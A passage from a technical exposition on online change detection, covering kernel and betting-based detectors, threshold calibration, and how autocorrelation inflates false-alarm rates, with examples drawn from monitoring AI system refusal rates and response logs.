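For an ARL of 10,080, this threshold is 6.57. Its derivation adds up the probabilities of heavily overlapping comparisons and allows for the noisiest possible data, so the threshold is conservative and detection is slow. In the example of the doubled standard deviation, the detector would need about 450 changed observations to reach the threshold, even with a long history and an ideal split, while a CUSUM given both distributions needs about 11. If the operator wants at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the threshold has to grow over time, reaching 7.7 at observation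 10,080 and 8.6 at the millionth.

Wei and Xie approximate the ARL instead of bounding it. In its simplest form, their result is

$$\mathrm{ARL} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,b\,e^{b^2/2}}{w},$$

which gives $b = 4.62$ for an ARL of 10,080 and a maximum window of 50. It treats $Z_B$ as normally distributed, but MMD estimates have a long right tail. For a single normal score with bandwidth 1 and many reference blocks, a long window's $Z_B$ exceeds 4.62 about 0.4% of the time when nothing has changed, while the normal distribution would give 0.0002%. Wei and Xie offer a correction for skewness. It came reasonably close to simulated thresholds for normal data, less so for exponential and Laplace data, especially at high ARLs, and they suggest it as a starting point for tuning. Scan B has a similar problem. In the experiments of Nogara Notarianni and colleagues, it generally raised false alarms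 too soon when the target ARL was 2,000 or 5,000.

Simulation avoids these formulas but requires a way to generate normal data. The operator runs the detector on many streams without a change and adjusts the threshold until the average run length (ARL) matches the target. Run lengths are close to exponential, so an ARL estimated from 100 runs has a standard error of about 10%. For an ARL of 10,080, those runs use about a million observations. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun take a shortcut in their experiments by setting the threshold to the value that the statistic exceeds at a share $1/\mathrm{ARL}$ of time steps. Because successive windows overlap, these exceedances cluster, so the average wait for the first one is longer than the target, by an amount that may differ between detectors.

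When the distribution of normal observations is unknown, the operator can resample instead of simulating. The operator draws observations from the reference sample with replacement, joins them into artificial streams and calibrates the detector on those streams. Several kernel detectors use this bootstrap to set their thresholds. The bootstrap cannot produce rare events that are missing from the reference sample, and it destroys any autocorrelation.

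All these thresholds assume independence. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun define the stream as "independent random variables"; Wei and Xie, Jiang and Bodenham, and Nogara Notarianni and colleagues all assume independent, identically distributed observations before the change. The comparisons below use NEWMA and MMDEW thresholds calibrated on independent simulated data. Wei and Xie call the assumption "often unrealistic" and state, without giving the proof, that their delay approximation also holds for weakly dependent observations after the change, but this does not extend to false alarms. The threshold in Boniece and colleagues' monitor, by contrast, allows for dependence.

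### Delays in simulation

Wei and Xie compared detectors at a target ARL of 1,000. Every coordinate was standard normal until the change, which came after 100 observations. The table gives each detector's average delay over the runs in which it found the change. The last column is for a windowed likelihood-ratio test that assumes normal data. All rows except the second are for data with 20 coordinates.

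| Distribution after the change | Online kernel CUSUM | Scan B | KCUSUM | Normal likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mixture | 28.6 | 35.4 | 296 | 30.9 |
| Normal mixture, 50 coordinates | 47.1 | 49.6 | 399 | 393 |
| Laplace | 14.7 | 26.5 | 391 | 33.9 |
| Exponential | 20.7 | 32.8 | 385 | 44.4 |
| Uniform | 5.4 | 15.2 | 215 | 10.4 |

Searching over windows helped most when the change was quick to detect, as with the uniform distribution, because a fixed window still contains mostly old data that soon after a change. A CUSUM that knew both distributions took 13.3 observations to detect the change to the first mixture and 2.0 for the mixture with 50 coordinates. The second change was therefore much easier to detect in principle, but both kernel detectors took longer to find it, as expected given their loss of sensitivity in high dimensions.

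Early false alarms were sometimes more frequent than intended. If run lengths are geometric with an ARL of 1,000, about 95 of 1,000 runs should end in a false alarm before observation 100. For the first mixture, 206 runs did so with each of the two window-based kernel detectors. For the last three changes, the count was between 95 and 109 for the kernel CUSUM and between 130 and 155 for Scan B.

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun repeated part of this experiment with 1,000 frequencies and a change after only 64 observations. They gave a reference sample of 1,000 observations to Scan B and the kernel CUSUM, but not to their own detector. Their detector still had the shortest average delay for changes to a normal mixture, a Laplace distribution and a uniform distribution. It also had the shortest average delay on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, where the digit changed from 0 to another.

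Jiang and Bodenham ranked the methods differently. In one experiment, they gave each method 50 observations to settle, aimed for an ARL of about 500 and introduced a change after 100 observations in 20 coordinates. Their thresholds followed the running mean and variance of each statistic.

| Change in every coordinate | OKAFF | Random-feature grid | MMDEW | NEWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from 0 to 1 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 179 | 764 |
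| Mean from 0 to −4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 72 |
| Variance from 1 to 0.3 | 12.7 | 25.0 | 671 | 861 |
| Variance from 1 to 2.5 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 808 |

A delay longer than the ARL means that the detector did no better than waiting for its next false alarm. NEWMA's results reflect the short settling period, with about 40% of its runs ending in a false alarm before the change, compared with 5% to 7% for OKAFF. The random-feature grid was faster than OKAFF for both mean shifts, which is consistent with how $S_t$ only dips when the mean moves. With 250 observations to settle and fixed thresholds, no method was fastest for every change. OKAFF did best when the variance shrank, and had a clear advantage when it fell in only five of the 20 coordinates. MMDEW was generally fastest for normal mixtures but often missed reductions in variance.

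On 28 annotated real series, the average F1 scores were 0.78 for OKAFF, 0.75 for MMDEW, 0.69 for NEWMA and 0.65 for the random-feature grid. For each series, Jiang and Bodenham report each method's best result across 80 combinations of settings for OKAFF, 120 for NEWMA and 20 for each of the others. Trying more combinations gives a method more chances to fit a series well by luck, so OKAFF's small lead over MMDEW is weak evidence that it is the better detector.

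These comparisons did not include KQT-EWMA. With 4,096 reference observations, Nogara Notarianni and colleagues found that its ARLs stayed close to targets from 500 to 5,000 on five real datasets with up to 28 coordinates. Its detection delay on those datasets was about half that of an earlier version with box-shaped bins. On datasets with 48 and 50 coordinates, it raised false alarms too early, although its thresholds should not depend on the dimension. They attribute this to a poor estimate of the covariance matrix that defines the distances. This probably happens because the same observations determine both the distances and the sizes of the balls, so new observations tend to lie slightly farther from the centres than the reference observations do. An operator with enough data could estimate the covariance matrix from one part of the reference sample and fit the bins to another.

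## Sequential tests based on betting

Most kernel detectors need a threshold calibrated by simulation or approximation. Tests based on betting avoid this step because their threshold is the target average run length (ARL). They instead assume that, while nothing changes, nobody can expect to make money by betting on the next observation.

### Evidence as wealth

A bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each observation, the bettor uses the past to choose a payoff $r_t$, which depends on the coming observation, and a stake $\lambda_t$ small enough that no loss can exceed the wealth. The outcome multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda_t r_t$. The bettor cannot expect to gain if

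$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le 0,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ again stands for everything observed up to the previous step. Under this condition no strategy can raise the expected wealth above 1, so a large wealth is evidence against the condition.

Suppose a system refuses 10% of requests, independently of the past. Let the payoff be $X_t - 0.1$, with $X_t = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let the stake be 2. A refusal multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and any other response multiplies it by 0.8, so the expected factor is $0.1\times2.8+0.9\times0.8=1$. If the refusal rate rises to 30%, the expected factor becomes 1.4, and the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.15 per request on average.

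An e-process, such as the bettor's wealth, is a non-negative running score $E_t$ with $\mathbb{E}[E_\tau]\le1$ at every stopping time $\tau$ when nothing has changed. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ in that case is at most $\alpha$, so a threshold of 100 limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

A single bettor is slow to react to a late change. In the refusal example, log wealth falls by about 0.098 per request in normal operation, even though expected wealth stays at 1. After 1,000 normal requests, the bettor would need about 640 requests at the higher refusal rate to recover the original stake.

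Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this by adding a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every step and monitoring the bettors' total wealth. When nothing has changed, the expected total can't exceed the money paid in. An e-detector is any non-negative running score $M_t$ with this property,

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}[\tau]\quad\text{for every stopping time }\tau.$$

The ARL guarantee follows in two steps. Let $N$ be the first time that $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If there is a positive probability that this never happens, the ARL is infinite. Otherwise

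$$\mathbb{E}[N]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[M_N]\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha,$$

where the first inequality is the definition of an e-detector and the second holds because the alarm occurs only at or above $1/\alpha$. Applying the definition to the earlier of $N$ and a fixed time $m$ also gives $\Pr(N\le m)\le\alpha m$. With one observation a minute and a threshold of 10,080, the probability of a false alarm on the first day is therefore at most 14%. An ARL guarantee alone gives no such limit.

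### The recursion in numbers

If all the bettors place the same bets, their total wealth follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, with the betting factor in place of the likelihood ratio:

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t),\qquad M_0=0.$$

With a threshold of 10,000 and a return of zero on every bet, $M_t=t$ and the alarm comes at step 10,000. If a change occurs when $M$ is zero and every bet then returns 20%, the total after $t$ steps is $6(1.2^t-1)$. This is 31 after ten steps, 224 after twenty and 8,813 after forty, and passes the threshold at step 41. If 1,000 steps with zero returns come before the change, $M$ starts from 1,000 and the same 20% returns bring it past the threshold in 13 steps.

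A CUSUM version monitors the maximum wealth of any bettor instead of the sum. With zero returns it stays at 1, which shows how conservative the threshold $1/\alpha$ can be. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the operator has no data to set a tighter threshold, because at the same threshold the sum never raises an alarm later than the maximum.

An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator can divide the money among several strategies. If one of ten strategies earns 20% per step and the others lose everything, the alarm comes at step 54, compared with step 41 for the winning strategy alone. The operator can also give later bettors smaller starting sums, so that the sums total at most 1. This limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

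### Betting on ranks

In the refusal example, the operator knows the normal rate. Conformal test martingales are wealth processes that do not require this, because they bet on ranks. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, first reduce each observation to a score $s_i$ and then compute

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n: s_i<s_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i\le n: s_i=s_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If response lengths of 120, 300 and 210 tokens precede one of 90, the new length is the lowest of four, and $p_4$ falls at random between 0 and 0.25.

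If the observations are exchangeable, the values $p_1,p_2,\dots$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A bet on low ranks multiplies the wealth by $1.5-p_n$, and a bet on high ranks multiplies it by $0.5+p_n$. Both factors average 1 if the values are uniform. The Simple Jumper strategy starts with a third of the wealth on each bet and keeps a third unbet, and before each step it redistributes 1% of the total equally among the three. For an endless stream, exchangeability is almost equivalent to independent observations from one unknown distribution.

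The choice of score strongly affects the delay. Vovk and colleagues ran their detectors on 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones, each group in random order. With a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of one million, the median delay was 27 wines when the score was the distance to the nearest wine in a training set, 51 when it was the signed error of a neural network that predicted wine quality, and 562 when it was the absolute error of another type of predictor. Well after the change, the wealth stopped growing in some runs because the red wines had joined the comparison group and their ranks had started to look normal.

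Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved that older conformal methods can be very slow to detect a change. In one example, a single bettor that has raised no false alarm needs at least about 9% as many observations after a late change as came before it, so a change after a million observations would go undetected for at least about 90,000 more. Conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors can have delays of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{ARL}}$. New versions of these detectors start bettors at every step, learn the score and spread their money over many bets. Their delay matches the delay law's $\log(\mathrm{ARL})/D$ to first order, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This result applies to late changes and assumes independent observations.

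### A bet that learns what changed

A score fixed in advance works well only if it suits the change that occurs. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the bettor revise the score after every observation. The bettor proposes a witness function $\hat f_t$, which should be high for changed data and low for normal data. One candidate, from kernel methods, is an observation's average similarity to recent data minus its average similarity to reference data. If those samples represented the two distributions exactly, the function's expected value would differ between them by the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

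To make the game fair, the payoff must subtract the witness function's normal average, which the operator doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set of $m$ normal observations $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$:

$$r_{m,t}=\hat f_t(X_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\hat f_t(Z_i).$$

They prove that, with this payoff in the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion and threshold $1/\alpha$, the limiting ARL as $m$ grows is at least $1/\alpha$. The stream and the calibration set must consist of independent observations from the same distribution. The bettor may learn from the past stream but not from the calibration set, and must choose bounded functions from a class simple enough for sample averages to be accurate for all of them at once. The theorem also requires a technical condition on run lengths and gives no rate of convergence.

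Estimating the average witness value from a finite calibration set can introduce an error that favours the bettor. In one of the paper's simulations the witness values have a standard deviation of 0.22, so an average estimated from 30 calibration observations has a standard error of 0.04. With a stake of 0.5, an error of that size in the bettor's favour produces an expected gain of 2% per step. At a steady 2%, the recursion reaches 10,000 in 267 steps. An error in the other direction makes runs very long, which can keep the ARL high even when some calibration sets cause early alarms. In the simulations, the ARL fell short of its target only with ten calibration observations and a target of 10,000. At a threshold of 300, the alarm times with 30 calibration observations were close to those with the exact average.

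The learned witness function $\hat f_t$ is the predicted probability from a logistic regression. At each step, the bettor estimates when a change may have occurred and fits the regression to separate the observations before that time from those after it. One version uses embeddings, another uses features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from those embeddings, and a third uses concepts from a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The language model lists key phrases for each observation, and a clustering algorithm groups them into topics. The language model then turns the topics that have changed most into yes/no questions and answers them for every observation. An ensemble averages the embedding and concept detectors.

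Zhou and colleagues compared these adaptive monitors with conformal detectors whose scores were fixed in advance. One fixed score was the distance from the centre of the normal data, and another was the similarity to a written description of the true change. They used 30 calibration observations and three real-world datasets:

| Data | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning ambience rises from 52% to 88% | Concepts, then ensemble |
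| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then concepts |
| Clinicians' edits to notes drafted by an AI scribe | Supplier updates the scribe's model | Ensemble and embeddings |

On the reviews, the concept monitor detected the change only slightly later than a reference detector that was given the change's true direction in embedding space. The fixed score based on a written description of the change was surprisingly slow there, which suggests that such a description poorly predicts the change's direction in embedding space.

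The scribe data came from rheumatology notes at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive monitors were substantially faster than the fixed ones. The language model's questions also helped explain the change. The average share of "yes" answers fell from 79% to 60% for questions about whether the drafts had unneeded content or clinicians removed it, consistent with rheumatologists' reports. The hospital's AI operations team found this version more useful for deciding what to improve. This version cost about $14 per stream of 250 notes.

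These results are good evidence that a learned score helps when nobody can predict the change, but the comparison also varied the type of detector, because the fixed scores used conformal ranks and the Simple Jumper. Zhou and colleagues checked for false alarms on reviews and photographs without a change, but not for the concept monitor, whose validity they infer from its construction. That construction requires the language model to answer consistently over time, so an unannounced update to the model could cause an alarm by itself. They built every stream by sampling at random from a pool, which removes any autocorrelation in the original records.

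### When the last observation predicts the next

Consider the first-order autoregression

$$X_t=aX_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal variables and $X_1$ is standard normal. Every observation then has the same standard normal distribution, and the correlation between neighbours is $a$. Nothing ever changes.

Let the witness function be 1 if the new observation falls on the same side of zero as the last one and −1 otherwise. Its average over the marginal distribution is zero, so the game looks fair however large the calibration set is. But the next observation repeats the sign of the last with probability $\frac12+\arcsin(a)/\pi$, which is two thirds for $a=0.5$. A bettor who stakes a third of the wealth each time multiplies it by 4/3 after a correct guess and by 2/3 after a wrong one. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average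 by $\frac23\log\frac43+\frac13\log\frac23\approx0.057$ per step, so the wealth reaches 10,000 after about 163 observations. With one observation a minute, the test raises a false alarm in under three hours, instead of after an average of at least a week.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last column is for the best possible bettor, who knows the autoregression and bets with the ratio of the conditional to the marginal density. That bettor's log-wealth grows by $-\frac12\log(1-a^2)$ per step.

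| Correlation $a$ | Probability of repeating the sign | Steps to 10,000, betting on signs | Steps to 10,000, best bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | about 1,100 | 451 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 163 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 49 | 18 |

The bettor does not need to know $a$ in advance. In *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, Saha and Ramdas (2023) reveal the values of two observations at a time but not their order, and the bettor bets on the order. Under exchangeability, both orders are equally likely. The bettor estimates the autoregression from earlier data, and Saha and Ramdas prove that the wealth grows exponentially for any stationary normal autoregression with $a\neq0$. In hourly measurements of six air pollutants in Beijing, the evidence against exchangeability grew for all six. These rejections are correct for a test of exchangeability, but an operator who wants to know whether the distribution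 has changed would count them as false alarms.

Some betting strategies are less likely than others to profit from dependence between observations. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal testing*, simulated binary streams that repeat the previous value 60% or 90% of the time, with zeros and ones equally common. Conformal bets designed for these patterns grew rapidly, but the Simple Jumper did poorly. It would therefore avoid false alarms on such a stream, but only because it is poorly suited to the pattern. A strategy that bets using an adaptive classifier is more likely to raise false alarms. If response lengths drift upward for an hour by chance, the classifier can mistake the drift for a change, learn to bet on long responses, and profit while the drift lasts. Even a fixed bet can raise false alarms, because positive autocorrelation increases the variance of accumulated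 returns.

### Fair games for dependent streams

The guarantee holds again if the payoff subtracts the witness function's conditional expectation given the past, $\mathbb{E}[\hat f_t(X_t)\mid\mathcal{F}_{t-1}]$, instead of its average over the marginal distribution. Shin and colleagues' framework requires only that each betting factor has a conditional expectation of at most 1, so the observations need not be independent or identically distributed. The operator therefore needs a null hypothesis that concerns conditional distributions and holds during normal behaviour.

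The most specific null hypothesis is a complete model of the next observation given the past. For the autoregression, the operator would bet on the prediction error $X_t-aX_{t-1}$, whose conditional mean is zero. The model must be accurate, because a bettor can exploit its errors even if nothing changes. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the model assumes 0.4 but has the correct marginal distribution, the best bettor's wealth reaches 10,000 after about 1,000 observations.

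A weaker null hypothesis only sets an upper limit on the conditional mean. For example, it might state that the probability of refusal never exceeds 15%, whatever came before. It allows any dependence within that limit. Shin and colleagues applied this approach to a basketball team's score margins, treating an expected margin of at most −1 point as normal, and detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season. When refusals cluster, the limit can become too loose to be useful. If the overall refusal rate is 10% but the rate immediately after a refusal is 60%, the limit must be at least 60%.

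Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, handle an unknown normal value by running a detector for every candidate value and monitoring the smallest result. The alarm therefore comes only when no single value fits the whole record. For bounded observations, the bets remain fair if the conditional mean is constant. The spread may then depend on past observations, but the mean may not, which excludes the autoregression. For a record of zeros and ones, this condition excludes all dependence, because the conditional mean determines the whole conditional distribution.

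Saha and Ramdas also construct a detector for dependent binary records. Its null hypothesis is a two-state Markov chain, in which the next value depends only on the current one, with fixed but unknown probabilities. Clumped refusals can satisfy this null hypothesis, but a change from scattered to clumped refusals violates it even if the overall rate stays the same, so the detector can respond to that change. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) studies sequential tests for chains with any finite number of states. Neither null hypothesis covers a stream whose next state also depends on earlier states. Weighted conformal martingales relax exchangeability differently, to allow for shifts in the inputs.

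Another possibility is to make the unit of observation large enough to contain the dependence. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors the scores that a verifier gives to each step of an AI agent's task. Its null hypothesis is that these scores follow the joint distribution of scores in successful runs. This distribution can include any dependence between steps, so only separate runs must be independent. Because the method has to estimate the likelihood ratio, it does not rely on the threshold $1/\alpha$. Instead, it sets the threshold using the highest value that the estimated ratio reaches in each successful calibration run. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs with 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 successful calibration runs.

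This method detects failing runs rather than changes over time, but an operator could use the same idea on a stream by placing one bet per conversation. The game would be fair despite dependence within conversations, as long as the conversations are independent of each other and come from the same distribution. A shared cache or an outage that affects many users at once would break that condition.

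## How autocorrelation causes false alarms

Autocorrelation also causes false alarms in methods that don't use betting. Most thresholds depend on an estimate of how far an average moves by chance. When neighbouring observations resemble each other, averages move farther than they would if the observations were independent, so a threshold that assumes independence is too low.

### Where the dependence comes from

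Long answers tend to follow long answers within a conversation because the turns share a user, a topic and a growing context. Retries, caches and users' reactions to earlier answers also make neighbouring entries correlated, and a busy server slows every request for minutes at a time. Chang and Ghafariasl (2025) point out in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* that collecting observations quickly is enough to make adjacent ones correlated.

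Dashboard smoothing also adds autocorrelation. A five-minute rolling average recorded every minute shares four of its five minutes with the previous value, so successive values have a correlation of 0.8 even if the underlying observations are independent.

### The variance of a long average

For a stationary stream with variance $\sigma^2$ and autocorrelation $\rho(h)$, the average of $n$ observations has variance

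$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X_n) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac hn\right)\rho(h)\right],$$

because $n-h$ pairs of observations lie $h$ steps apart and each pair counts twice. If the autocorrelations fade fast enough, the bracket approaches

$$\kappa = 1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\rho(h)$$

as $n$ grows. The product $\kappa\sigma^2$ is the long-run variance, and $\kappa$ is the variance inflation factor. An average of $n$ dependent observations is as noisy as an average of $n/\kappa$ independent ones, so $n/\kappa$ is the effective sample size.

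In the first-order autoregression with coefficient $a$, $\rho(h)=a^h$ and $\kappa=(1+a)/(1-a)$. When $a=0.8$, $\kappa=9$, so the standard error of a long average is three times its value under independence. If an operator sets a limit at three standard errors calculated under independence, the limit is only one actual standard error from the mean, and the average crosses it about 32% of the time instead of 0.27%. The factor is smaller for short windows, at 5.4 for 10 observations and 8.6 for 100.

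The correlation between neighbours does not determine $\kappa$ by itself. The five-minute rolling average also has a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, but its $\kappa$ is 5 because its correlations reach zero at a gap of five. Dependence is harder to recognise when conversations are interleaved. Suppose each conversation has ten turns and any two of its turns have a correlation of 0.3. For windows much longer than a conversation, $\kappa$ is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$, whatever the order of the log. But if 50 conversations run at once, the next entry usually belongs to another conversation, so the correlation between neighbours in the log is below 0.01.

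The effect on Page's CUSUM is even larger. For the chart that adds up $x-0.5$, the ARL in a normal autoregression grows with the threshold $b$ roughly like $e^{b/\kappa}$ instead of $e^b$. Ignoring constant factors, an ARL of 10,080 requires a threshold of about 83 instead of 9.2 when $\kappa=9$. After a rise of one standard deviation, the chart's sum grows by half a unit per observation, so the delay increases from about 18 to about 166 observations.

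### Some changes are affected more than others

A chart for the spread averages squared deviations, which are also autocorrelated. If two standard normal variables have correlation $\rho$, their squares have correlation $\rho^2$. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, squared deviations therefore have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.64 and an inflation factor of $1.64/0.36\approx4.6$, about half the factor for the mean. The table gives both factors and the share of long windows that cross a nominal three-sigma limit.

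| Correlation between neighbours | Inflation, mean | Limit crossed, mean | Inflation, squares | Limit crossed, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.00002% | 1.7 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.27% | 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.4% | 1.08 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8.3% | 1.7 | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 32% | 4.6 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 63% | 20 | 50% |

With negative correlation, the chart for the mean almost never raises a false alarm, while the chart for the spread raises too many. The chart for the spread can also raise too many when the observations are uncorrelated. Suppose that each observation is normal with mean zero and variance $0.5+0.5x^2$, where $x$ is the previous observation. No two observations are correlated, so $\kappa$ is 1 for the mean, but large values still cluster, and $\kappa$ is 3 for the squares.

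### What happens to the MMD

A kernel compares many features at once, and each has its own inflation factor. Subtracting the mean embedding from every feature vector gives a centred kernel, which has the expansion

$$\bar k(x,y) = \sum_{\ell}\lambda_\ell\,\psi_\ell(x)\,\psi_\ell(y).$$

The functions $\psi_\ell$ have mean zero and variance one under normal behaviour, and for a single observation they are uncorrelated with each other. The squared distance between the average feature vector of $n$ observations and the true mean embedding, multiplied by $n$, is then

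$$n\,\|\hat\mu-\mu_P\|^2 = \sum_\ell \lambda_\ell\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^n\psi_\ell(X_t)\right)^2.$$

For independent observations, each bracket approaches an independent standard normal variable $Z_\ell$, and the whole expression approaches $\sum_\ell\lambda_\ell Z_\ell^2$. *A general framework for the analysis of kernel-based tests* (2022) gives this kind of limit, a weighted sum of independent squared normals, for the squared MMD between two samples.

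With dependence, the brackets still become normal, but their variances and covariances change. Boniece and colleagues prove for their monitor that the limit depends on

$$g_{\ell\ell'} = \sum_{r=-\infty}^{\infty}\mathrm{Cov}\big(\psi_\ell(X_0),\,\psi_{\ell'}(X_r)\big),$$

which adds up covariances at every gap. The squared normals are now correlated, as Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, point out. A rotation of the feature space makes them independent again and turns the limit into $\sum_j\omega_j Z_j^2$. The new weights $\omega_j$ are the eigenvalues of the long-run covariance in feature space, whereas the $\lambda_\ell$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance of a single observation.

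This limit requires dependence to fade as observations get further apart in time. Ghoshal and Shao (2026), in *Resampling-free Inference for Time Series via RKHS Embedding*, derive the normal limit in feature space from a mixing condition. The mixing coefficient $\alpha(m)$ bounds how far events $m$ steps apart can depart from independence. For a bounded kernel, it is enough for $\alpha(m)$ to fall slightly faster than $1/m$. Many autoregressions satisfy this condition because their $\alpha(m)$ falls exponentially.

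The weights grow more when the kernel's bandwidth is larger. In the normal autoregression with coefficient 0.8, the sum of the weights is 2.4 times its value for independent data with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.25, 5.9 times with bandwidth 1, 8.4 times with bandwidth 3 and 8.9 times with bandwidth 10. A wide kernel responds mostly to the mean, so the sum grows by nearly the full factor of 9. A narrow kernel responds more to fine features, whose correlations fade faster.

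Autocorrelation can heavily bias the estimate of the squared MMD. With a bandwidth of 1, the estimate averages 0.040 instead of zero for two stretches of 100 autocorrelated observations from the same distribution, far enough apart to be independent of each other. This bias is about five times the standard deviation the estimate would have if all the observations were independent. It is also over 40% of 0.094, the squared MMD that results from doubling the standard deviation of the observations.

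### Why shuffling gives the wrong threshold

A permutation test sets its threshold at a high quantile of the MMD values from shuffled copies of the pooled samples. Because shuffling destroys the autocorrelation, these values approximately follow the distribution with weights $\lambda_\ell$, while the statistic from the unshuffled data follows the one with weights $\omega_j$. A longer record does not help, because the ratio between the two sets of weights does not depend on $n$. A bootstrap that draws single observations from the reference sample fails because it also destroys the autocorrelation.

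Chwialkowski and colleagues ran the permutation test on pairs of 500-draw samples from the same two-dimensional normal distribution, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. When all draws were independent, the test gave false alarms in 4.0% of trials. The rate rose to 52.8% when one sample came from a Gibbs sampler, which repeatedly redraws each coordinate given the other, and to 68.0% when both did. The coordinates have a correlation of 0.94, which gives each an autocorrelation of about 0.875 from one Gibbs draw to the next. The inflation factor is therefore 15, so 500 Gibbs draws estimate the mean about as precisely as 33 independent ones.

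A second experiment compared synthetic sounds with identical distributions, built from an autoregression with coefficient 0.8. The permutation test wrongly rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions in 97.0% of trials with sample sizes of 300 and 200, and in 99.5% with sample sizes of 900 and 600.

### False-alarm rates of simpler tests

Simpler tests for a change in the mean fail in the same way. In *Change-Point Detection under Dependence Based on Two-Sample U-Statistics*, Dehling, Fried and colleagues (2013) simulated 4,000 autoregressive series for each setting, each with 200 observations and no change. They applied an offline CUSUM test, which compares the values before and after every possible change point, and a Wilcoxon test, which does the same with ranks. Both tests used thresholds set for a nominal 5% false alarm rate on independent data. The table shows how often each test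 reported a change.

| Correlation between neighbours | CUSUM, normal noise | Wilcoxon, normal noise | CUSUM, heavy tails | Wilcoxon, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 0.4 | 34.2% | 24.5% | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| 0.8 | 91.5% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 82.7% |

With inflation factors of 2.3 and 9, the CUSUM test would have false-alarm rates of 41% and 99% on very long records, so the simulated rates are roughly what the formula predicts for a short record. Using ranks limits the effect of outliers but does little about dependence, because the ranks of neighbouring observations are correlated too.

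Methods designed for dependent data raise far fewer false alarms, but sometimes still too many. Ghoshal and Shao found that, at a correlation of 0.5, a test calibrated by resampling whole blocks detected a change in 10.4% of unchanged records with blocks of five observations, and in 7.1% with blocks of ten.

### The cost in power

Raising the threshold until false alarms are rare again makes real changes harder to detect. If autocorrelation inflates the variance of the mean by a factor of 9, a reference day of 1,440 observations estimates the normal mean only as precisely as 160 independent observations would. A comparison of two long averages then needs nine times as many observations to detect a given shift in the mean as reliably as it would with independent data.

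A detector that accounts for the autoregression can do better, but only when the change is abrupt. It predicts each observation from the last, and with $a=0.8$ its prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.6. When the mean jumps by one standard deviation, the first changed observation differs from its prediction by 1 on average and adds 1.39 units of evidence, compared with 0.5 for an independent stream. After that, the previous observation has shifted too, so the average error falls to 0.2 and each observation adds only 0.056 units. An ARL of 10,080 requires 9.2 units, which takes about 142 observations, compared with 18 for an independent stream. A jump of three standard deviations adds 12.5 units at the first changed observation, so autocorrelation makes very large jumps easier to detect.

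A test that ignores autocorrelation makes poor use of the first observation after a change. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) simulated records of 80 observations whose mean rose by two standard deviations after the twentieth observation. Each test's threshold was set to give a false-alarm rate of 1%. When autocorrelation was high, a test that ignored it had substantially less power than one that modelled it, and located the change less accurately.

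Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, found a similar gap in three records from telecommunications equipment, each with about 800,000 observations. They set every threshold to give a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million observations, allowing for the autocorrelation. A detector built for independent noise then flagged 889, 813 and 1,340 changes in the three records, while one that modelled the noise as an autoregression flagged 4,030, 2,697 and 2,890. For changes that both flagged, the average delays were 29.3, 5.8 and 42.0 observations with the first detector and 1.9, 1.4 and 6.4 with the second. Nobody had labelled the true changes, so some of the additional detections may be false, and the shorter delays are better evidence of the second detector's advantage than the higher counts.

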